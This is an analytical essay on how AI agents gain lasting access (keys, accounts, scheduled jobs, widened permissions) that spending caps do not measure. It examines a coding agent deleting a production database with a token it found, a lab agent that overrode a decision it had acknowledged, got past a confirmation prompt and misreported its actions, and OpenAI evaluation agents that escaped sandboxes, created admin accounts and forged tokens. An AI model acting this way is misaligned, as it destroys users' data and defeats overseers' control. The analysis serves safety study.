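# Control that budgets do not measure: credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs and permissions gained by AI agents

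## What a budget counts and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as editing files, running programs, querying a database or placing an order. The people and companies that run agents, called operators, commonly limit them with a budget, which is a cap on a metered resource. A metered resource is anything counted as the agent uses it up, such as money, computing time or text tokens. (A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers count and price a model's input and output in tokens.) An operator can set a budget for a user, a whole organisation or a single run, which is one execution of an agent on one task from start to shutdown.

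A budget limits what an agent consumes. It does not measure control, which is the ability to change or use a system, now or later, whether or not anyone exercises that ability. An agent that has used a few cents' worth of text tokens may have acquired a password, an account or a scheduled program that still works long after the run ends. A cap on consumption does little to prevent this because of how agents reach outside systems.

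### How an agent acts on other systems

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the operator specifies which operations are available, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and the operator's code or an Anthropic server performs the operation and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or something stops it.

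The service that receives the request, such as a code-hosting site, decides whether to carry it out by checking a credential, which is anything that proves a right to use a system. Examples are a password, an API key (a string with which a program identifies itself to a service) and an access token (a string that gives whoever holds it certain rights). Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it permits. The service compares the request with the scope and accepts or refuses it. The service usually receives no information about the task, the operator's instructions or the model's reasoning behind the request.

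*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines these ideas exactly. A permission is a pair of one operation and one resource, such as writing to repository A. An agent's effective authority at a given moment is the set of all permissions it can exercise, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, and it often holds credentials of its own. An agent can therefore act with a key's full scope without ever seeing the key, because the program that executes its requests holds it.

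Either a user delegates authority to an agent, which then acts in the user's name and with the user's rights, or the organisation gives the agent its own identity. This is usually a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts keep the agent's actions separate from the user's in the logs, and an administrator can close one without locking anybody out. But employers close a person's account when that person resigns or retires, and no such event prompts them to close a service account.

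Parkinson and colleagues use a running example in which an agent has more access than its task needs. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with a classic personal access token. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. If the user wants only a summary of the open issues in one repository, two read-only tools for that repository are enough. A narrower access token would do, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. People issue the wide access token so that they don't have to issue another when the task changes. The summary would use about the same number of text tokens with either access token.

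### What caps stop well

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) formally defines a budget as a set of limits on the total consumption of each metered resource, and exceeding any one limit ends the run. A sample contract in the paper allows 100,000 text tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten iterations and five dollars of external cost. The number of text tokens a model call uses is known only when the call returns, so a cap can prevent later calls but not the call that exceeds it. In one trial, the monitor halted an agent with an allowance of 40,000 text tokens after it had used 56,000.

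Commercial products work similarly. Anthropic's *CLI reference* for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists one option that stops a run when its estimated spending reaches a dollar amount and another that limits the number of turns. Spending by subagents (further agents that the main one starts) counts toward the dollar cap, though the total can still exceed it. For an organisation or project, OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert, which notifies someone while traffic continues, and a hard limit, after which requests return an error. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets monthly spending caps of $500 to $200,000 for its standard customer tiers, along with limits on requests and text tokens per minute, and gives their purpose as reducing unintentional overspending and distributing capacity fairly.

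Caps are designed to stop runaway loops, and it is hard to doubt that they do. Ye and Tan give a secondhand account of a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. If the spending was even, a $500 cap would have ended the loop within about three hours. In their own experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a cap of 50,000 text tokens and three iterations, average use fell from 34,606 to 3,461 text tokens, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The capped agents also received prompts about their remaining allowance, and the uncapped agents could go through six iterations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text-token cap.

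Large purchases are the other case where a budget works well, because the money spent and the harm done are nearly the same. But the cap has to cover all the agents together. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each limited to $50,000 per order, in a company willing to bear $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit over 300 runs. When each order was instead charged to a shared balance before it went out, every run stayed within the limit.

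### The central claim

A budget limits the total resources that an agent's actions use. The agent's control depends on which actions it can still take afterwards, and an ordinary budget does not link the two.

The claim is easy to put in symbols. *BAGEN* (2026), a paper on whether agents can estimate their own costs, separates internal cost (the text tokens that a model generates) from external cost (whatever the agent commits in its environment), and treats each as a running total. Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the costs of the n actions in a run, in whichever unit the operator meters. A budget B is then the condition

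c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

Let Aₙ be the agent's effective authority after its last action, in the sense of Parkinson and colleagues: the set of operations on resources that it could still bring about. The inequality does not constrain Aₙ. An agent may use all of B on a long analysis and leave its authority unchanged, or use a hundredth of B and end with administrator rights over a server.

Providers charge for a model call by the length of its input and output. A request to list the files in a folder and a request to create an administrator account are each a line or two long, so they cost about the same. The effect of the account request depends on the receiving service's rules and the scope of the credential sent with it, and the price reflects neither. The price also doesn't reflect how long the access lasts, because metering stops when the run ends, while an access right remains until it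 expires or someone removes it.

Reaching a cap does not remove access either. When an organisation hits its tier's monthly cap, Anthropic pauses its use of the API until the first day of the next month. The pause blocks requests to the model, but it is not a revocation, which makes a credential, account or permission stop working. A database password that the agent obtained from another service is unaffected, because it works without any call to a model.

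A cap limits how many actions an agent can take, and so loosely limits how many keys it can create. Using access later may also require money or compute, which is a serious objection to worrying about access on its own. The budgets operators can buy today count money, time and text tokens, but an operator could in principle link a budget to access by metering something else. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose charging each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery and revocation. They note that a plain counter would treat a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract the same, despite the very different losses they leave. Parkinson and colleagues would charge an agent for each minute it holds extra authority. The first design exists as a simulation and the second as a proposal with a worked example, and both need someone to decide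 beforehand how much to charge for an action or a permission.

People who design agent systems already make this distinction. Ye and Tan's contract lists permitted tools separately from resource caps, so an agent engaged for data analysis may not call a payment service, however much of its allowance is left. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, likewise treats cost, required data-access permissions, duration and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task delegated to an agent. It is a mistake to set a task's cost and assume that the other characteristics are settled too.

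### Four routes to lasting access

An agent can obtain a credential by asking a service to issue a key or by finding one in a file it has permission to read. Either way, it uses only the text tokens of the request or the file. Anyone who holds a copy of the credential can use everything within its scope, because the service checks the string and not who presents it. The credential works until it expires or the issuer revokes it, even if the agent deletes its copy. A GitHub App, an integration that an owner installs on chosen repositories, can issue access tokens that expire after one hour, while access tokens issued at OpenAI, in an incident involving its package server, were valid for a year. Revocation also takes time to spread. Parkinson and colleagues note that systems may cache an access token and that requests already under way will complete.

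Creating an account on a public website takes the text tokens needed to fill in a form, plus whatever proof the site requires, often an email address or a phone number. Inside an organisation, an agent with sufficient rights can create one with a single request. The agent gains an identity that can hold its own permissions and, on many services, issue more credentials. Revoking the agent's original key may therefore leave the new account working. Accounts usually have no expiry date, so the new one remains until someone notices it among the legitimate accounts and an administrator or the site's owner disables it.

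An AI agent can leave behind a persistent job, which is a process or scheduled task that runs or restarts without a new human request. Setting one up takes a command or a line in a scheduler's file. The job can then act with the rights of the account that owns it, without needing a model. For example, a job that copies a folder every night is ordinary code that uses no text tokens, so a text-token cap will not count it. Product limits can also have gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's dollar cap applies only in the non-interactive "print" mode, where users cannot start background sessions, so the cap is not available for those sessions. A job ends when someone deletes the schedule entry or shuts down the machine. Stopping the process alone may not be enough, since the scheduler can start it again.

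An agent **widens a permission** when it edits a policy or settings file, or asks a person to approve a broader right, so that its existing accounts and credentials can do more than before. An inventory of keys and accounts would look the same before and after, which makes this the hardest kind of gain to find by counting. Asking takes little effort, and people tend to agree. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some permissions end with the session, while others last until someone changes them back. A Claude Code user, for instance, can let the agent edit an additional directory for one session, or add the directory to the settings, where it persists for later ones.

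An agent can also combine these routes, for example by using an account to issue a credential and a scheduled job to use it. An administrator who removes the job still leaves the account and the credential in place, and both matter more than the job.

### A key for a year under a $20 cap

This example is hypothetical. An operator gives an agent a task that should take two hours and caps the run at $20. During the task, the agent asks a service to create an API key. Suppose the agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and this step takes 1,000 text tokens of input and 500 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and its *Pricing* page both give the model's list price in September 2026 as $4 per million text tokens of input and $20 per million of output.

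| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 | $0.004 |
| Output | 500 × $20 / 1,000,000 | $0.010 |
| Cost of the step | $0.004 + $0.010 | $0.014 |
| Share of the cap | $0.014 / $20 | 0.07% |
| Life of a one-year key against the task | 8,760 hours / 2 hours | 4,380 times |

A step would still use only a small share of the cap if its input were much longer than 1,000 text tokens, as it may be, because the model rereads the history of the run at every step. Suppose the history is 100,000 text tokens long. If the provider has stored it from the previous step, reading it costs $0.20 per million tokens, which adds two cents and brings the step to 0.17% of the cap. If the model has to read all of it at full price, the step costs about 41 cents, or 2% of the cap.

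On the original figures, the cap would have to be below 1.4 cents to prevent the agent from obtaining the key, which is too low for any two-hour task. A $20 cap would cover 1,428 such keys. The price also doesn't depend on what the key can do. A key valid for a year costs the agent the same 1.4 cents as a key valid for an hour, and a key that can delete the whole store costs the same as one that can only read one folder. The service's owner decides which lifetimes and scopes are available, and may have no connection with whoever set the cap.

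If the agent later uses the key for a paid service, the charge will appear on the bill of the account the key belongs to, in the month of use, long after the $20 budget has closed.

### Mandate, leftover and acquisition

Standing access is access that still works after the task it was obtained for has ended. Someone can end up with the same key in quite different ways, some of them innocent.

In the most ordinary case, standing access comes from an agent doing exactly what its operator asked. Suppose an operator asks for a nightly sales report, and the agent creates a service account, a key that can read the sales database and a scheduled job, all of which are necessary. In March the company drops the report, but the key is valid until December, so from March onward it is standing access.

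Accidental leftovers arise when an agent creates something temporary, such as a key to test a connection, and does not remove it. Budgets can contribute to this, because the strict form of enforcement that Ye and Tan describe halts an agent as soon as it breaches a cap, and an agent that left its cleanup for the end will never reach it. An operator who tightens the cap for safety may sometimes end up with more abandoned keys.

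Deliberate acquisition means that the agent obtained access that its task did not call for or its instructions forbade, and took steps aimed at having it. "Deliberate" describes the pattern of the agent's actions and any reasoning the model wrote down, and does not require a view about what, if anything, the model wants.

A key left over by accident opens the same database as one that an agent went looking for. The difference matters for deciding what went wrong, because the sales report calls for an expiry date, the forgotten test key for automatic removal at the end of a run, and deliberate acquisition for a closer look at the model and its instructions. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the operator's original request, the transcript of the run and a log of what the key did later. The service's own list of keys typically gives a name, a scope and a creation date, which seldom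 show why the key exists.

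## Permissions wider than the task: a deleted database and an agent that extended itself

A permission can be wider than a task needs because someone issued it too wide before the run or because the agent widened it during the run. The receiving service treats both cases alike. If A₀ is the agent's effective authority at the start of the run and Aₙ is its authority after the last action, a permission that was too wide from the start is in A₀, while one the agent gained is only in Aₙ. Whoever issues credentials can shrink A₀ by issuing narrower ones, but an agent that can change its own permissions needs a limit it cannot edit.

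### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small American company, sells software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and fleets. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a coding product from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day.

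According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting the volume. A single request deleted the production volume and the backups kept with it in about nine seconds. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

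On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were still paying through the payment processor but were missing from the restored database.

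When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Newspapers gave a lot of space to this "confession", but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards in reply to a question. The one rule it quotes at length also fits the event badly. That rule forbids destructive commands to git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane argues that the product's built-in rules and his own project rules both failed. At the least, neither set of written rules stopped the request, and nothing required Railway's system to have access to them.

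Some readers objected that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He probably didn't intend to give the agent that access. But effective authority, as Parkinson and colleagues define it, covers every credential an agent can reach, so A₀ included the power to delete the volume from the moment the agent could read that file. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, argues similarly in Alger (2026), *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, that an agent that can find the access token and call the delete function has in effect received privileged access, regardless of its instructions. His point holds, though his company sells products for managing such access, which is a reason to read his remedies with care.

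### Why an access token for domains could delete storage

Crane writes that Railway's access tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one effectively gives full administrator rights. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in the company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists four kinds of access, from broad to narrow, and states that the token in this case was of the broadest kind.

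| Kind of access | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to | Yes; this was the kind in use |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if issued for production |
| OAuth | What a user explicitly grants to an outside application | Only if the user had granted it |

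Each side is partly right. Railway let customers confine an access token to one project or environment, which contradicts Crane. But the first three kinds limit where an access token works but not what it can do there. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the case, points out that even the project kind permits anything within its environment. A script that only changes domain settings in production would therefore carry an access token that can also delete production storage. Crane's team had created the access token for managing domains, but nothing in it recorded or enforced that purpose.

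Abdelwahab's statement that the right scope existed is therefore too generous to Railway. An access token confined to staging should have prevented the loss, but it would have been useless for managing production domains. A token confined to production would have worked for that task, but it would also have permitted the deletion. OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve particular rights for an application, allows finer limits, but Railway built it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, and a developer writing a small script would be unlikely to start there. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

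The request was valid because the scope was wide, and it took effect at once because Railway's programming interface, which scripts and agents use, deleted volumes immediately. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

### What PocketOS recovered, and what the agent kept

PocketOS got its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote on Saturday that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He later credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out, in an interview for the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Leib dates the recovery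 to Sunday, 26 April, while *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) says Crane confirmed it on Monday. Either way, the restoration was quick, but customers went without three months of bookings for well over a day.

Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This reduces the harm a mistaken request can do, whatever caused the request. But an agent with an account-wide access token still has permission to delete a production volume, and someone has to notice within two days to prevent the loss.

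The harm was severe, but the request that deleted the volume was only a line or two of text. It cost almost nothing, so no practical budget cap would have stopped it. The agent gained no lasting control. It created no account, key or scheduled job, and it did not extend the rights of the access token it found. The standing risk came from that token, which people had left in a file before the agent started work.

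### "Continué" and 107 new skills

An agent at the University of Cincinnati came closer to extending itself. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from shell logs, messages and configuration files. A laboratory that studies the geography of disease used six agents in its daily work. The main agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was always on, and talked with the head of the laboratory over a messaging app. An oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work, but only when the head opened an oversight session.

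The main agent could run any command that its user account allowed, and no program checked the commands before they ran. It also had 17 skills, packages that equip an agent for particular tasks, such as searching the medical literature. Its written guidelines included instructions to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking", but did not mention installing software.

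The head of the laboratory had told both agents about a new developer tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then messaged the main agent not to proceed with the installation, and the main agent acknowledged the message. The decision existed only as that message, and no setting on the machine enforced it.

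About six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent replied, accurately, that the laboratory's systems were brittle, and said that the new tool was the solution. The head answered "Continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that, with his approval, it would install the tool, and it ran the first command in the same turn, before he could reply. The next steps are listed below, timed from when he forwarded the thread.

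| Minute | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | To install the tool's skills | A confirmation prompt stopped it |
| 4 | To install them without the prompt | 107 skills installed, list of skills overwritten |
| 6 | To set up a sign-in for the tool | Failed, because a program was missing |
| 7 | To install that program for the whole machine | Succeeded |
| 9 | To set up the sign-in again | Failed, because it needed further software |
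| 10 | To install that software as administrator | Refused, because the account had no administrator rights |
| 12 | | The head wrote "Stop", and the agent stopped |

The agent treated each failure as a technical obstacle and moved to a more powerful command without asking again. The escalation ended because the machine rejected the administrator command and a person happened to be watching two minutes later.

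The repair took much longer. After 18 hours the oversight agent found the program installed for the whole machine during a routine review and removed it. It missed the 107 new skills and the damaged list, which no longer included the 17 original skills, although their files were intact. Until a fuller review found and repaired both problems on the third day, the system could have loaded any of the new skills. The laboratory also updated the main agent's configuration to include a "zero tolerance" rule on system changes. That rule is another written instruction, the kind of limit that had just failed, and Cuadros and Maiga conclude that a machine has to enforce such decisions.

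The agent widened its permissions less than one might expect from the number 107. Its account already had the right to install software, so the installation used a permission that was too wide from the start. The new skills were for Google Workspace, Google's suite for mail, calendars and documents, and without a working sign-in they had no account to act on. If the sign-in had succeeded, the agent would have gained programmatic access to mail, calendars and cloud services for the first time, according to the study, although the study also lists calendar and email drafting among the original skills. The administrator command would also have widened the agent's rights over the machine, but both the sign-in and the command failed. The skills stayed installed for three days, ready for use if anyone had later set up the sign-in for another reason.

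### What one logged case can show

Cuadros and Maiga propose that ordinary content, written for people and not meant to manipulate, can lead an agent to take actions nobody authorised. They provisionally call this "ambient persuasion". The case cannot establish that it occurred, because the agent had recommended the same tool before it saw the thread, its guidelines conflicted, and it had broad access with no check on its commands. Any of these might have been enough to cause the action. The model may also have lost track of which instruction took priority. Finding out what the thread contributed would require running the same system many times with and without the thread.

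A single case cannot show how often such events happen. The laboratory had run the agent with similar access for about two weeks without a comparable event, which is too short to tell whether this was a rare accident or something to expect every month. The study covers one model in one permissive set-up. The corresponding author built the system, operated it and took part in the conversation, a conflict of interest that the paper declares.

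The logs are good evidence for narrower claims. They show that an agent acknowledged a refusal and acted against it within hours, that it went from a chat to an attempted administrator command in about ten minutes, and that a routine review missed most of what it had left behind. One well-documented instance is enough to show that each of these can happen. The logs are also far better evidence than the agent's own accounts. Its first report to the oversight agent described an installation that had failed for lack of a component and asked for a better way to manage such components, so an investigator who relied on that report would have tried to fix the installation. When the head later questioned the agent in a structured debrief, it described the same events as a violation of a direct order.

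### Root access during a cybersecurity evaluation

The agent was refused administrator rights on the machine in Cincinnati, but two agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI obtained such rights. OpenAI described the episode in a technical report published in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. On 9 July 2026, an agent running an internal research model gained root access (full administrative control) to the machine that hosted its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Later that night, a second agent independently gained the same access. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then got past them.

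These agents did widen their own permissions, since Aₙ included root access and A₀ did not. An evaluation only measures a model, but training can make such steps more likely. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only whether the task is solved, an agent that took over the machine gets the same score as one that used the tools provided. Like a budget, the score then leaves out access, but training also reinforces whatever the score fails to penalise.

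OpenAI's investigation found a trend that fits this explanation. During training, the models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses and to use their tools in unintended ways. The company takes this as a sign that training was gradually reinforcing such behaviour. That is plausible, but models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more openings even if it was never rewarded for using them. Comparing these models with others trained on the same tasks, but with a grader that penalised such actions, would help separate the two explanations.

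Agents sometimes had a reason to look for ways around their restrictions because of the tasks they were given. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not mean to release. According to the technical report, on 8 May one agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it could not access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent worked on it at length and tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet through the same server.

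According to a passage of the report that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, agents rarely gave up on their evaluation tasks, and some turned to riskier and out-of-bounds strategies as they used more reasoning effort. This supports the use of budgets, because reasoning consumes text tokens and a tighter cap might end some runs before the agent tries to get access it was not given. But the cap would be unreliable protection, since the agent at PocketOS needed only one request, and the one in Cincinnati tried to get administrator rights ten minutes after it received an article.

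Root access inside a sandbox should end when the operator discards the sandbox, but these agents had root access on the machine outside it, where it could last until somebody rebuilt that machine. A tendency that training has strengthened is stored in the model's weights, so every later run of that model starts with it.

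## Administrator accounts made by agents inside OpenAI's package server

During its cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI also lost control of a server that many of its sandboxes shared. Agents gained administrator rights on it on 26 June 2026, lost them when staff took the server offline on 5 July, and gained them again on 13 July through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running another model used what the earlier agents had left on the server, then gained control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud.

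Almost all the public dates and counts for these events come from OpenAI, most of them from the technical report it published in August. One outside team examined some of the events during six days at OpenAI's premises, working for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The team analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI agents read them, and only one transcript dated from before 6 July. Its remit did not include confirming OpenAI's statements or examining anything after 13 July. The account of what happened on 19 July therefore relies on OpenAI and on CrowdStrike, a security company that helped OpenAI validate its main findings.

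### ExploitGym and the shared server

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives the agent a target program with a specified weakness. The agent must exploit it to retrieve a flag, which is arbitrary data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with a command line and ordinary programming tools but no direct connection to the internet.

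Programmers install packages, ready-made pieces of software that their own programs depend on, and most packages come from public websites. To let agents install them from inside a container, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog server that stores packages and fetches missing ones from the internet. Any container that could install a package could send requests to this server, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the environment "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July, and said that network access was limited to installing packages.

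Many containers used the same Artifactory credential by design. Sharing a credential makes containers easier to set up, but the credential then doesn't identify which agent sent a request to the server. And if one agent finds a new use for the credential, every other agent that holds it can use it the same way.

The agents involved ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the research model's training to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. This model dominated later events, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July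 ran on it.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left out several safeguards that its customers' agents have. The agents ran without a classifier to block dangerous hacking activity, the system prompts (standing instructions) that encourage production agents to stay within bounds, or a second model to review actions that needed higher permissions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production prompt and its surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made that measurement itself, after the incident, and describes the experiments as preliminary. Even at a hundredth of the original rate, some attempts could still occur when tens of thousands of agents run in parallel, as they did in July, and all the agents can use an administrator account that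 one of them makes.

The difficulty of some tasks also pushed agents to look elsewhere. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the server. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets (roughly 270 to 360 tasks) cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Because only 198 tasks were unsolved, models must have found the right flag for some supposedly impossible tasks, unless the estimate is too high. They could have obtained those flags another way, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had got the flag.

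### Two accounts in 22 minutes

On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, agents working on ExploitGym used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator access token. They created two administrator accounts, one at 20:28 and one at 20:37. Both were local accounts, stored in Artifactory's own user list and not dependent on any identity elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI has published a fragment of one agent's reasoning from the moment it noticed its new rights, which includes the line "Try create user/admin, change ourselves." The access token already carried those rights, so the agent did not need an account to use them, though an account could outlast the token. The agent does not mention this advantage in the published fragment, so its reason for wanting an account is unclear. Making one still fits the description of deliberate acquisition, because no ExploitGym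 task requires an administrator account on the package server.

The number of accounts is slightly uncertain. OpenAI's timeline lists two, with their names and times, but the main text of its report describes only one, and staff who examined the server in July recorded finding one "unauthorized persistent" user. They may have missed the other account, or the main text may be less complete than the timeline.

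At 23:01, less than three hours after obtaining the access token, agents downloaded a plugin to the server. A plugin is a script that an administrator adds to Artifactory to give it new functions. An administrator account let the agents manage users, permissions and stored packages. The plugins also let them run commands on the underlying machine, with the rights of the Artifactory service. OpenAI confirms the first use of a plugin at 04:55 on 29 June and describes the result as persistent control.

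The agents kept this access until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. An alert on 27 June had led staff to investigate the evaluation but not to stop it. While restoring the server on 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account, the plugins, new repositories (named storage areas for packages) and altered settings. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Because the outage led staff to the account and the plugins, agents that used the server less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

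### One-year access tokens on the rebuilt server

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July. Wijk and colleagues describe it as freshly initialised, so the old accounts and plugins were gone. Staff stopped giving new containers the shared credential, blocked the part of the server that contained the flaw, restricted the kinds of request agents could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight that night agents were reaching the internet through the new server.

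Removing the shared credential had a limited effect because the rebuilt server still answered some requests that carried no credential. On 9 July at 16:03, it issued access tokens that were valid for a year and belonged to no named account. Agents later tried and failed to obtain administrator rights, which suggests that the tokens had a narrow scope, though OpenAI does not list what they permitted.

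The longest runs in these evaluations lasted days, so nobody needed a year-long access token. OpenAI does not explain whether the agents requested that lifetime or the server set it by default. If it was the default, an agent with a harmless purpose would have received the same kind of token, and the remedy would be to shorten the default lifetime. A specific request for a year would be better evidence that the agent wanted lasting access.

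From 9 July, agents also tampered with the server's store of container images, the files from which new containers start. They stored their own image under the name of one that the evaluations trusted. They wanted a target container to start from their image so that they could control the target and complete their task. Any container that later started under the trusted name could have run their code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Such an image could give an agent control over containers that do not exist yet, and a review of accounts and credentials would not reveal it.

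### What a signing key does

On 13 July at 08:46, agents exploited another unknown flaw, ran code inside Artifactory and copied its signing key. They then used the key to make an administrator access token, which the server accepted.

A signing key is the secret with which a server marks the access tokens it issues as genuine. An access token of this type contains a statement, for example that its holder is an administrator until a certain date, followed by a signature computed from that statement. Call the statement m, the signing key k and the signature s. To issue the access token, the server computes

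s = Sign(k, m).

When someone presents the access token, the server uses a public key p that matches k, and accepts the statement if

Verify(p, m, s) = true.

Producing a valid s for a new statement is practically impossible without k, but anyone who has k can do it on any machine. The check uses only the statement, the signature and the public key, so it does not show who computed the signature. A server can add other checks, such as comparing each access token with a record of those it has issued, but Artifactory accepted the agents' forgery.

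An account differs from a signing key because it has an entry on the server. An administrator can see it in the list of users, examine its permissions and delete it. The holder of a signing key need not appear in that list, and can forge access tokens that claim any user's rights for any period. Revoking one forged token has little effect because the holder can quickly make another. The server's owner has to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it, so every program that relied on one needs a new token.

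By 09:16, half an hour after taking the key, agents had used a forged access token to read eight administrator-only parts of the server's interface. According to OpenAI, these gave them a full list of users, groups, permissions and licences. Wijk and colleagues, whose investigation ended with that day, neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's claim, and write that they are not sure how the agents used their administrator credentials, if at all.

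### How agents of another model regained access on 19 July

The earlier agents had left the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging access tokens in a part of Artifactory's store that anyone could read without a credential. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run found these files, decrypted the key and made a new administrator access token. They did not need an implant, a program that keeps running on a machine and takes an intruder's commands. Intruders who want to return to a machine usually leave one, and defenders look for implants and remove them.

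These agents ran on a different internal model, which OpenAI also did not intend to release. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing to launch, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The new agents could repeat what the research model's agents had done without any memory of it, because the files contained everything they needed.

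In Parkinson and colleagues' terms, the run's effective authority at the start, A₀, already included administrator rights over Artifactory. No one had granted these rights, and they did not appear in the run's configuration, but any agent that looked through the store could get them. The agent at PocketOS also found a powerful credential in a file, but people had left that one there. At OpenAI, a later run started with authority that an earlier run had gained.

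OpenAI says the agents went on from the package server to gain administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and supervises containers. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the service where OpenAI stored them. The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, but OpenAI does not report that agents used these to interfere with monitoring. At 15:59 the agents gained root access on a machine in the cluster. They also created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to other machines, and these could have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

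At 16:48, an agent created another Artifactory administrator account. The agent could already create administrator access tokens on demand, so the account added little to its control. Responders still had to delete the account, which they did eight hours later.

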